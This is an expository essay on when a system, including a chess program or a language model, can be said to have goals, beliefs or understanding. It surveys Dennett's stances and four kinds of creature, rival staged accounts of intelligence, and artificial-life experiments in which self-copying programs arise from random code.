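# How Intelligence Emerges in Stages, and When an Artificial System Has Goals, Beliefs or Understanding

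## What it means to say that a system has goals, beliefs or understanding

Someone who plays against a chess program may say that it wants to get its queen out early. The remark is useful because an opponent who accepts it can plan to chase the queen. It is much less clear what would make the remark true. It may be enough that the program reliably plays that way, or the program may also need to contain something, such as a stored preference, that represents an early queen move and causes it. Or the remark may be strictly false of a machine, just a way of speaking that people carry over from human opponents.

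Philosophers of mind ask when it is correct to attribute a mental state to a system, such as a wasp, a rat, a thermostat or a chat assistant. Another line of thought, found in biology and psychology as well as philosophy, starts from how minds came about and arranges them in stages, ordered by increasingly powerful ways of choosing behaviour. The stages run from things that merely copy themselves to animals with fixed instincts, then to animals that learn from reward, that plan, and that learn from others. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme of four kinds of creature is one example of such an account.

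### The terms

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about. In this sense, checkmate is a goal of a chess program, and so is moving the queen early if the program keeps finding ways to do it. People disagree about whether having a goal requires more than this.

The everyday notion of belief is broad. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it as the attitude of regarding something as true, which takes no active reflection. Ordinary adults believe that they have heads, for example, though they rarely think about it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). For animals and machines, it helps to define belief more explicitly, as a state that presents the world as being a certain way, can be wrong, and guides what the system does. Neither a photograph of a chessboard nor a loose wire in a chess computer is a belief in this sense, because the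 photograph presents a position without guiding any moves, and the wire may affect the moves but presents nothing.

Understanding is a grasp of what words or things are about and how they relate to each other, as opposed to producing the right output. A student who has memorised a winning line of chess plays it perfectly but is lost as soon as the opponent departs from it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2026) apply the distinction cognitive science makes between performance and competence in people. They argue that performance on a task is at best defeasible evidence of competence, and that a competent system can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

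This section has not yet covered consciousness, meaning whether it feels like anything to be the system, and the main theories of belief don't cover it either. Dennett's account attributes beliefs and desires without regard to consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the theory that thinking runs on an inner language includes almost nothing about consciousness. A philosopher may still hold that only conscious beings have beliefs, but that claim needs a separate argument.

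### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971) asked in *Intentional Systems* how a person playing against a chess computer might predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the effects of the input through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice because there are far too many variables. People do use the physical stance when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that an unplugged computer will not reply to a move.

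From the design stance, the player ignores the physics and relies on knowing what each part of the system is for. Someone who has the program can work out the response by following its instructions, at whatever level of detail is convenient: transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole components that generate strategies and test their consequences. The prediction holds only as long as every part does its job.

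By 1971, in Dennett's judgement, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. The only option left to an opponent was to ask what a good player would do. The opponent supposes that the machine has goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules and the position) and certain information, and then calculates the most rational move given these. This is the intentional stance, the method of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent may even have to consider whether the computer has registered that he cannot see four moves ahead, or that he likes to exchange knights for bishops.

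The computer "has information" about the board, in the sense needed here, only if the information is available for choosing moves. Storing it is not enough. Dennett's example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English. In a sense he possesses all the information in it, but none of it can affect what he does. Information that is available for choosing moves is already close to belief.

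Predictions from the intentional stance are risky because they assume that a system is both well designed and working properly. They fail if the hardware breaks, or if the program runs exactly as written but the programmer wrote it badly. Anyone using the stance therefore needs some reason to expect good design. For the chess program, that reason is the programmers' skill, and for living things it is natural selection. Dennett imagines explorers on a distant planet who predict what its completely unfamiliar inhabitants will do by asking what creatures with those needs, in those surroundings, ought to want and notice. Similarly, anyone who sees a mouse facing a cat at one hole and cheese at the other can predict which way it will go without having read any maze experiments.

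### Interpretationism and the reality of patterns

The stances are methods of prediction. Interpretationism adds an account of what makes an attribution true. On this view, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them captures a real pattern in its behaviour. The remark about bringing the queen out early is therefore true if it captures such a pattern in the program's games, and nobody has to examine the program's internal workings to check.

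Many readers have taken Dennett to hold something weaker, either that beliefs are useful fictions or that talk of belief is shorthand for behaviour. These readings have some basis in his early writing. In 1971 Dennett wrote that his definition of an intentional system does not say that such systems "really have beliefs and desires", only that ascribing them explains and predicts what the systems do, and he called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic. Stephen Stich, a critic of the theory, built on passages like this one. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he reads Dennett as counting any object as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally.

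Twenty years later, Dennett (1991) explained in *Real Patterns* the sense in which he thought beliefs were real. He compares them to centres of gravity, which are abstract objects that can't be found by cutting something open but belong in science because they represent real forces. His argument uses a definition of pattern from information theory. The crudest way to transmit a picture of 900 black and white dots is dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black bars with a few errors, a shorter message is enough: "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". A pattern exists in the data if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

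The bars can contain some noise and still be a pattern, and the limit can be calculated with standard information theory. If noise flips each dot with probability p, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to record the errors, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). That is roughly 420 bits with a tenth of the dots flipped and roughly 730 with a quarter flipped, so even quite corrupted bars are still a pattern. With half the dots flipped, recording the errors takes the full 900 bits and the bars can no longer be detected.

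Dennett then applies the idea to a chess player built in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. The game is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours among its eight turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell turns off. This rule alone determines what happens in the grid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of roughly ten trillion cells and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who recognised the configuration as a chess player could instead work out White's best move. The second method is sometimes wrong but takes far less computation, and Dennett's point is that it can work only if there is some order in the grid.

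This largely rules out the reading on which beliefs are fictions. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, which also has an elaborate system of patterns, but he remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. He also insists that beliefs have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the difference depends far more on what passers-by believe when they read it than on the colour of its lettering.

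The behaviourist reading fails for another reason. A traditional behaviourist wants to translate each belief into a disposition to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection, which goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm in 1957. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and does not want to get wet, so the translation keeps bringing back the mental terms it was meant to remove. Dennett never attempted such a translation, and he said that the circularity was no accident. He held from the start that attributions of belief and desire depend on one another, so an interpreter tests the whole set against behaviour.

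But Dennett's realism is mild. He allows that two interpreters could attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person and disagree about what she will do at an important moment, yet predict her behavior equally well over the long run, each dismissing their failures as noise. He thinks no deeper fact settles which beliefs she has in such a case. Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, thought rival interpretations were more like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different ways. Dennett's view is more uncomfortable because it implies that there is sometimes no fact about what a system was trying to do.

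### Representationalism

Representationalists disagree, holding that beliefs and goals require inner states that carry content and cause behaviour in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. In Jerry Fodor's version, which is the strongest, the inner states are sentences in a "language of thought". His best-known argument starts from the fact that people who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, as one would expect if thoughts are built from reusable parts. Other representationalists agree that thoughts have such parts but think they are arranged more like a map than a sentence.

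Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions for an inner state to have content. The state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Suppose a chess program keeps a record of where the opposing queen stands. The record changes when the queen moves, and the program uses it to choose a reply, so it meets both conditions. It must also be possible for the state to misrepresent. If both flies and bees set off a certain state in a frog's brain, a simple causal theory implies that the state means "fly or bee", so the frog could never be mistaken. The usual remedy, which is the core idea of teleosemantics, is to appeal to what evolution or learning selected the state to detect.

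Dennett brought up a version of the early-queen remark when he reviewed Fodor's 1975 book on the language of thought. A programmer had told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's play, but none of the program's many explicit representations meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the rest of the computation. If the remark was true, a system can have a belief without having an inner state with that content.

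The standard reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, distinguishes the data a program works on from the rules it works by. The positions of the pieces are data, and the program must represent them explicitly to compute with them. Rules can be built in without being written down anywhere, and in any computing device some rules have to be built in this way. So Fodor can treat bringing the queen out early as a rule and keep his theory. The reply is a sound defence, but it requires the representationalist to say that the programmer, in describing the program as thinking something, was talking loosely about how it works.

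The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary visitor from space, Rudolfo, who gives interpretationists a stronger case. He settles in the United States, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every respect like a person who knows when tax returns are due. It seems natural to say that he believes they are due on April 15, even though nobody knows what is inside his head. A representationalist can answer that this is a reasonable guess about his insides, but that it could be wrong. The two sides disagree about whether opening him up could ever show that he had no beliefs.

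A representation counts as a belief only if the system can use it to draw inferences and to work out how to achieve its goals. Finding symbols inside a system is therefore not enough to show that it has beliefs. An ordinary computer explicitly manipulates ones and zeros when it multiplies two numbers, but nobody credits it with thoughts about each digit.

### How engineers train language models

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have made the dispute practical, and philosophers disagree about whether they have beliefs at all. Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, adjusting its millions or billions of numerical weights in small steps to reduce its errors. They then train it further on example conversations and by reinforcement, which strengthens the tendencies that produce high-scoring responses. A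 response might score well because human raters preferred it or because it gave the correct answer to a problem.

Training a system to predict text does not show whether it can believe or reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts text and so can do neither. This inference overlooks the system's later training and confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full description of what it does. To decide whether the system has beliefs, interpretationists will want to look at the trained system's behaviour, and representationalists at the states inside it.

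### Why stages need criteria

In a staged account of intelligence, one creature merely reacts, the next wants something, and a third has a picture of the world. These descriptions rest on the assumption, usually made without argument, that some added capacity makes each new word appropriate. Justifying or overturning that assumption requires a criterion of attribution, which specifies when each word applies.

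Fred Dretske, a representationalist, uses the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets aligned with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets lead the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Dretske accepts that the magnets represent the direction of safer water, but he denies that the bacteria have beliefs in the full sense. He thinks a believer needs many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning which things are associated. Learning, a stage in most staged accounts, is therefore also part of his criterion for belief.

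The chess computer of 1971 met Dennett's criterion because treating it as rational was the only manageable way to predict it. It would have done so even if its programmers had written every rule and it had never learned anything. By Dretske's standard, such a machine has no full-fledged beliefs, however well it plays. Dretske considered the exact boundary largely a matter of terminology. But a staged account in which belief begins with learning adopts his standard over Dennett's, and that choice needs a justification.

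## Dennett's four kinds of creature and other accounts in stages

In his own staged account, Dennett ranks creatures by how they manage to do the right thing, but he does not say at which stage belief begins. Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, described intelligence as the capacity to "mine the past for the sake of the future". His creatures differ in whose past they can draw on and in what happens to them when they make mistakes.

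Dennett called his scheme the Tower of Generate-and-Test. To generate and test is to produce variants, try them and keep those that do well, and each floor of the tower adds a way of doing this. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett (1996) revised the version he had published a year earlier in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*.

Darwinian creatures are the simplest of Dennett's four kinds. Their genes fix their behaviour at birth, so it can improve only through natural selection, not within an individual's lifetime. Some of their descendants are what Dennett calls Skinnerian creatures, after the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. Experience can adjust their behaviour, and they are born with reinforcers, which are signals that make an action more or less likely to recur. They try one action after another until something works. Learning in this way from the good or bad consequences of one's own actions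 is called instrumental learning. A creature would soon die if its reinforcers made it repeat actions that injured it.

Popperian creatures reject bad actions before performing them. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures can also use tools that others have designed. In the lecture *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had pointed out that a pair of scissors is both a result of intelligence and a source of it. Designing scissors took intelligence, and having a pair lets someone do clever things more quickly and safely. Words are the most important tools of this kind. The lecture adds science as a further stage, in which people generate and test ideas on purpose and make their mistakes in public so that others can help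 correct them.

### Explaining intelligence without presupposing it

The tower grew out of Dennett's defence of the law of effect, an unfashionable idea introduced by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The law holds roughly that creatures repeat actions that were followed by reward. Behaviourists tried to explain all learning with it and, in Dennett's judgement, failed in ever more sophisticated ways. But in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1978), he argued that every adequate psychology must contain some version of the law.

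Dennett's argument starts from what other social sciences leave psychology to explain. Economists can explain the law of supply and demand by assuming that buyers and sellers know what they want and are not fools, but psychologists have to explain how such creatures come to exist. Appealing to an intelligent creator, or to a clever little man at the controls of the brain, would leave intelligence unexplained. Natural selection avoids this problem because variation, inheritance and differences in survival require no intelligence. The law of effect avoids it in the same way. An animal starts with many more or less arbitrary links between situations and responses, and reward strengthens the links that happen to be useful.

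But a link can't earn a reward until it has caused some behaviour, and people and monkeys often seem to work out what to do without having tried it. Dennett therefore proposed that some creatures have an "inner environment", meaning any region inside them that gives feedback on possible actions before they happen. In some mutants this feedback would favour harmful actions, and in others it would make no difference. In a lucky few it would mostly favour useful actions, and they would out-compete creatures that could learn only by acting. Pain already does something similar, because it stops an animal from continuing with things that might kill it.

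For this to work, the physical states that the inner environment favours must normally play the same role in controlling behaviour, or the sorting would be random. Dennett says that states with such a role have content, and he gives accurate maps, true beliefs and sound plans as examples. This view comes close to teleosemantics, and it gives inner states a bigger part than his remarks on the chess program's early queen did. But he doesn't require such states for having beliefs. In *Kinds of Minds* he treats even a single receptor cell, which only responds when its signal arrives, as a minimal intentional system.

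Dennett also argues that all genuine learning involves generating and testing. He treats learning as a process in which a system redesigns itself, and the information that picks out the new design must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplied all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, as a caterpillar's guarantees a butterfly's, the system has developed without learning anything. Otherwise, something that nobody designed must have contributed, either a chance event inside the system or input it happened to receive from the world. Such contributions will improve a design more often than chance would only if the existing design can test them, keeping the good ones and rejecting the bad.

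The last step is the weakest, because so much can count as keeping and rejecting. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one perceived event predicts another, as when a dog learns that a bell predicts food. The dog need not try anything out, so Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, denies that such learning is a form of selection. Engineers who train a neural network usually calculate from its errors which way to shift each weight, instead of trying shifts at random. The principle is false of learning in general unless these cases count as selection. But if they count merely because the existing design determines how the system responds to unplanned input, the principle has very little content.

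As a fallback, Dennett notes that generate-and-test is inefficient unless the generator proposes mostly sensible candidates. He thinks a complete explanation of how it came to do so will always end in some earlier round of variation and selection, by evolution or by learning. The same explanation would cover the dog, whose capacity to be conditioned evolved. This claim is much more plausible, but it requires only that selection occurred somewhere in a learner's history, which is less than Dennett set out to prove in the paper.

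### One foraging problem, four creatures

Suppose fruit hangs from a branch over a ravine, and an animal on the bank can try five ways to get it. Pulling the branch in by its twigs brings the fruit within reach. Climbing out along the branch is fatal, because the wood is rotten. Shaking the trunk, digging at the roots and waiting for wind all achieve nothing.

A Darwinian creature stores one inherited response and no information about this tree. If the five responses are equally common at first, a fifth of the animals eat, a fifth fall and the other three fifths go hungry. An animal that errs dies or leaves no offspring. The next generation descends from the animals that pulled, so all of its members eat without any learning. As long as nothing changes, no other creature can do better. Dennett uses weaverbirds and their nests to make a similar point, that inborn routines can be astonishingly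 successful in a regular environment. But if the twigs of the next tree carry a poisonous sap, the whole generation still pulls them.

A Skinnerian creature stores its reinforcers, along with a record of how well each action has gone in each situation. It starts by choosing at random and keeps trying until it eats or dies. It is equally likely to try pulling or climbing first, so half the animals eat and half fall. More animals succeed than in the first Darwinian generation, but more also die, because those that would have gone hungry keep trying. The survivors can adapt if the twigs on the next tree only sting. A mistake may waste a Skinnerian creature's time or kill it, and the creature can't solve any problem in which the first mistake is fatal.

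A Popperian creature needs information about rotten wood and falling, in a form it can use before it acts. If nine animals in ten have information that rules out climbing, and the tenth has none and behaves like a Skinnerian creature, deaths drop from one in two to one in twenty. The information only has to rule out an action in time, so the animal doesn't need a working model of the ravine in its head. As Dennett remarks, a little hot stove in the head would have to be hot enough to burn a little finger. Pilots can train in simulators that closely reproduce the cockpit, but pilots who had only read a book about emergencies would also be far better off than pilots who learned by crashing. Mistakes made in thought waste only time, but false information is still dangerous, because an animal that wrongly imagines that the branch will hold may climb it straight away. The creature also can't solve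 a problem about which it has no relevant information, such as rot hidden beneath healthy bark.

A Gregorian creature might find a hooked pole that somebody left by the tree, or hear that the branch is rotten. It has to store what the words mean and how to use the pole, but it need not know how anyone found out about the branch. Someone else, perhaps long dead, made the original mistake and suffered the consequences. But a false warning can spread as easily as a true one and may keep a whole community away from good fruit. Without further investigation, the creature also can't solve a problem that nobody around it has solved. Science, which Dennett adds as an extra storey, addresses both weaknesses. He thinks that chimpanzees understand one another so little partly because they never share what they have observed, whereas people dispute each other's conclusions and ask for reasons.

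### Where one kind of creature ends and the next begins

Real animals are hard to sort into these four kinds. Rats that fall ill after eating something with a distinctive taste or smell will often avoid it after one such experience, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, asks whether such a rat is Popperian, since it might seem to have an inner model that it can quickly update. He answers that the mechanism has the same rationale as a Popperian one but is a crude substitute, easy to fool because it depends so mindlessly on smell. In *Kinds of Minds*, however, he had listed nausea and vertigo among the ways Popperian creatures filter their options. Some of these reactions don't involve working out consequences, and Godfrey-Smith thinks that counting them sets the standard for being Popperian much too low.

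The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck had observed that it is not obvious how gradual changes to existing traits could produce the apparent leaps in Dennett's scheme. In reply, Dennett conceded that he had skimped on the transitions and called all four creatures deliberate caricatures. He started to fill the gap by sketching partly Popperian creatures, to which some options immediately feel bad and others good, well before they make anything like a reasoned prediction.

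Dennett also warned against assuming that the creatures in his tower understand what they are doing. A Popperian creature is naturally pictured as a sensible person who builds a model and consults it before acting, but no real animal needs that kind of understanding to deal with its problems. He holds that competence usually comes first and comprehension later, if at all, and he recommends assuming that an animal lacks human-level comprehension until the evidence shows otherwise.

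What an animal produces is a poor guide to how it chooses. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest step by step, and a film would show both builders making the same movements, but their brain processes might have very little in common. A better test is to change the conditions of the task and see how the animal responds. In his 1994 lecture, Dennett describes an experiment in which the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, and they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. An animal that built dams because it foresaw their effect on the water level would presumably have left the loudspeakers alone.

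### Other ways of ordering minds

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, built on Dennett's idea to propose a looser ordering with six levels. Each level is a family of algorithms for choosing what to do. He thinks each level, if done well, is more powerful and general than the one before but takes more computation.

At level 1, a creature does what worked for its ancestors, such as swimming towards warmth. At level 2, it does what has worked for itself, as Dennett's Skinnerian creatures do. At level 3, it also imitates what it has seen work for a similar creature in a similar situation. At level 4, it imagines the results of various plans and picks the best one, as Dennett's Popperian creatures do.

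The top two levels concern ways of thinking. A planner needs settings for how many options to consider and how long to spend imagining each one. These settings are fixed up to level 4, and at level 5 the creature learns them from experience. At level 6 it can also adopt a way of thinking because it has worked for others, or because it predicts that it will work better. These last two abilities may not belong at the same level. Schoolchildren regularly copy methods of reasoning from their teachers, but it seems much harder to predict how an unfamiliar method would perform. Kokotajlo does not claim that his divisions are the best ones, and he expects a creature with the higher abilities to switch between levels. For example, someone may plan how to brush their teeth the first few times and then do it by habit, which takes less effort.

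Kokotajlo's level 5 has a counterpart in Dennett's 1975 paper. Dennett predicted that, after the inner environment evolved, learning would come to change the inner environment itself, so that creatures "learn better how to learn". By the 1990s he had made culture the fourth stage instead. Both are reasonable next steps for a creature that can already plan, and the argument about variation and selection doesn't determine which should come first.

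The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), focuses more on how an individual controls its own actions. He distinguishes four kinds of agent and links each to the ancient population in which he thinks it arose. Early vertebrates, which he models on living lizards, were goal-directed agents, which pursued goals flexibly and decided whether to act. Early mammals were intentional agents, which could compare possible actions before choosing one. Early great apes were rational agents, which could also monitor their own decisions and had some grasp of why things happen. Humans became socially normative agents, who form joint goals and hold themselves and each other to shared standards. In this scheme, a creature needs more than useful inherited responses to have goals. Tomasello treats nematode worms as acting without being agents in the full sense, although Dennett's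 intentional stance could readily be applied to them.

In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), the AI entrepreneur Max Bennett describes five breakthroughs in the evolution of the brain on the line that leads to humans. Early animals with a left and a right side could steer towards good things and away from bad ones. Early vertebrates learned by reinforcement, and early mammals could simulate events that were not happening. Early primates could model their own minds and those of others. Bennett calls this mentalizing, and he thinks it also helped them learn skills by watching. The last breakthrough was speech. Bennett links these abilities to changes in the brain and to methods in AI. For example, he uses reinforcement learning in machines to help explain what he thinks the early vertebrate brain was doing.

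| Account | What it ranks | Stages in order | Place of learning from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Ways of generating and testing behaviour | Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian, Gregorian | After planning |
| Kokotajlo | Algorithms for choosing actions and ways of thinking | Ancestors' success, own reward, imitation, imagined plans, learned thinking, copied or imagined thinking | Before planning, and again at the top |
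| Tomasello | Ways of controlling one's own actions | Goal-directed, intentional, rational, socially normative | Shared goals and norms come last |
| Bennett | Breakthroughs in the brain's history | Steering, reinforcing, simulating, mentalizing, speaking | After planning, with mentalizing |

The disagreement over learning from others is partly about wording. Kokotajlo means copying what a similar creature does, whereas Dennett reserves his top floor for creatures that use culturally designed tools. Dennett accepts that some animals without language imitate one another. The schemes also differ in substance, because Dennett's has no floor for an animal that copies others but can't plan.

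*Some different ways to think* orders minds by their inner representations rather than by how they choose behaviour. It starts with the forms that representation might take in perception, then moves on to thought that is increasingly independent of what the creature is perceiving. This ordering bears more directly on belief because it distinguishes creatures by what they can represent. For example, two animals might both learn from reward, although only one of them could represent fruit that was out of sight. The project began as a broad, rough framework like Dennett's, but it soon became so complicated that it sometimes felt like an attempt to reconstruct Kant's philosophy.

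### Four claims that a staged account can make

People who arrange minds in stages may be claiming that the stages appeared in that order in history. Bennett needs this claim because his breakthroughs are events in a single line of descent. It is less clear whether Dennett makes it. In *Kinds of Minds* he says that the floors of his tower almost certainly don't correspond to well-defined periods, and that different lineages took the steps in overlapping ways. Godfrey-Smith nevertheless reads him as wanting to describe actual historical stages. Kokotajlo could do without the historical claim, since he ranks algorithms by their power and the resources they need.

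One stage can come before another without being required for it. Printing came before the telephone, for example, but telephones don't depend on printing presses. Godfrey-Smith calls a structure "tower-like" if one ability must evolve before another, or at least always does, especially where creatures keep both. If they do keep both, every creature with the later ability also has the earlier one. A tower-like structure is compatible with the branching tree of evolution, because the later ability can arise on several branches, provided each already has the earlier one. A species that could plan but not learn from reward would be a counterexample to the claim that learning from reward always evolves before planning, unless its ancestors had that kind of learning and lost it.

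Dennett is most committed to the claim that one mechanism runs through all the stages. Dennett (2001) restates this claim in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, where he calls any product of earlier trial and error that speeds up later design work a "crane" and describes a mind as a crane made of cranes. The claim doesn't depend on the stages being in the right order, and the order could be right even if some stages worked by a different mechanism, as Godfrey-Smith believes of classical conditioning.

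The most ambitious claim is that the order holds for any mind, including artificial ones. Dennett's 1975 paper contains part of an argument for it. AI researchers may use any method that works, so a limit they can't get around is probably a limit on every possible intelligence. If their learning programs can't do without generate-and-test, then no learner can. Dennett admits that the argument assumes two things nobody can prove. One is that a complete psychology is possible, and the other is Church's thesis, roughly the claim that a simple idealised computer can carry out any procedure that needs no intelligence to follow. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that every learner generates and tests. It doesn't show that a machine must learn from reward before it can plan, and an engineer might well build a planner that never learns anything.

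Dennett could reply that the engineer did the learning. In the 2001 address he imagines a Dr Frankenstein whose robot types out a play called *Spamlet*. Frankenstein is the author if the text was already in the robot's memory, but the robot deserves much of the credit if it had to search through its memories, try out scenes and throw most of them away. Similarly, a planning machine that has never learned can owe its abilities to its builders' trial and error. But the claim about order then describes the history of the machine's design, and the machine itself may have skipped a stage.

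## Random programs that begin to copy themselves

Natural selection can improve Dennett's Darwinian creatures only because something already copies their genes. An account that aims to explain intelligence without presupposing it therefore needs an earlier stage, in which copying begins. Researchers in artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in computers, can look for that stage by filling a computer's memory with random programs and seeing whether any start to copy themselves.

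### Self-copying programs before 2024

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could build a copy of itself. It existed only on paper, as a pattern in a grid of simple cells. The machine carried a tape that described it. It followed the tape to build its offspring, then copied the tape so that the offspring had one too. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) contrasts this with red dye in water, which spreads its colour but which nobody would call a self-replicating organism.

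Later programmers mostly started with a copier they had written themselves. Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) began with a hand-written "ancestor", whose descendants included "parasites" that used other programs' code to copy themselves. Avida is similar, but it gives more running time to programs that carry out computations besides copying.

A few systems began without a copier. Walter Fontana (1990) let random functions act on one another, and the population often converged on the function that returns its input unchanged, which is a copier only in a trivial sense. In Coreworld, another system of that period, copiers made of two instructions often took over, and a more complex copier that the designers added died out.

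### The 2024 experiment

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so an average program starts with two or three instructions among bytes that do nothing. The instructions move two heads along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head to the other, and form loops. Instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself.

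In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the joined string from its first byte for a limited number of steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. In the standard version it also changes a few bytes at random. The computer never adds or removes a program, and no fitness function scores the programs to decide which survive.

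A copier can be hard to recognise, because it may copy only part of itself or put the copy in a slightly different place. The team therefore looked for takeovers, using a measure that they called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = H − K/n

Here H is the number of bits per byte needed to record the soup if one knows only how often each byte value occurs, K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the soup, and n is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the team used the size of the soup after ordinary text compression. In a random soup, H and K/n are both about 8 bits, so the difference is close to zero. If the soup fills with copies of one program whose 64 bytes all differ, H is 6 bits but the compressed soup is tiny, so the difference is nearly 6. The measure relies on the same idea as Dennett's definition of a pattern.

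One of the copiers that the team extracted uses the loop `[{.>]`. Both heads start on the first byte. The `{` moves the writing head one step left, so it first wraps around to the last byte of the joined pair. The `.` copies the byte under the reading head to the writing head's position, and the `>` moves the reading head one step right. The `]` sends the program back to the start of the loop unless the reading head is on a zero. After 64 rounds, the second half of the pair contains the whole first program backwards. Because this program is a palindrome, the backwards copy is also an exact one. The partner's original contents don't affect the result, because the copy overwrites them.

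Copiers took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of the team's 1,000 runs. In one run, the researchers labeled every byte and traced the first copier to a single program around epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup and disabled this copier, but a new family of copiers later took over.

The team concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other. When they stopped runs after 128 epochs, long enough for a copier already in the soup to spread, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Some early copiers are overwritten before they can spread, since half the time a copier is in the second half of the pair, where its partner may overwrite it. To measure how often early copiers succeed, the team planted one in each random soup, and it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of the runs. These figures suggest that only about one random soup in seventy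 contained a copier at the start. Takeovers were also about as common without mutation, so mutation wasn't responsible.

This reasoning has a gap. The short runs mainly test the 131,072 programs that each soup starts with, whereas a full run goes through about two billion successive versions of its programs. To show that interaction is good at finding copiers, the team would have had to give a purely random process as many attempts as a full run makes.

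### Languages with and without copiers

Copiers also appeared in other programming languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, almost every soup made the transition within 1,000 epochs. In soups that used the instructions of the Z80, a 1976 microprocessor, several generations of copiers replaced one another, and the later ones used the chip's commands for copying whole blocks of memory.

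No copier appeared in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the team could write was 60 bytes long, and a modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte copier. Planted copiers often took over in both languages, but random soups remained almost completely random after billions of executions. The chance that a particular 25-byte sequence appears at a given place in random bytes is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Other sequences would also work as copiers, but there were evidently too few for one to appear by chance in these runs.

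How easily copying emerges therefore depends heavily on how much of it the language's designers built in. Fischbacher (2025), in *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution*, adds that the soup's rules are very different from those of chemistry. For example, the program has to find the bracket that opens a loop by scanning backwards and counting the other brackets it passes, which he thinks a simple chemical machine could hardly do. He allows that real chemistry may be rich enough to produce evolution by some similar process.

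### An unbroken line from copiers to AI

In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) draws the much broader conclusion that intelligence is prediction, and that it has continued without a break from the first self-copying molecules to present-day AI. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said that everything alive models its surroundings in some way and acts to secure its own future. On this view, bacteria and mushrooms are intelligent, and so are language models, which predict text.

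Antikythera's *Origins*, the online edition of the book's first chapter, explains the growth of complexity by symbiogenesis, the merging of simpler living things into a larger one. The standard example is the bacteria that became the energy-producing parts of animal and plant cells. The chapter identifies the same process in the soup, where short scraps of code produce more code and eventually combine into a program that copies itself whole. It treats technology as the latest merger, between people and machines. It also argues that purpose appears along with copying, and calls a copier's code "obviously purposive" because one can work out what it does and because a mutation can break it.

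The chapter suggests that life will arise wherever there is computation, some randomness and enough time. SUBLEQ may be a counterexample, since it can carry out any computation but its soups haven't produced self-copiers, though they may need longer. Cotler and colleagues offer a stronger one. They built a grid system that can carry out any computation and proved that it can't contain a non-trivial self-copier. Its computing elements stop as soon as they meet or enter one another's territory, so none of them can pass on a description of itself.

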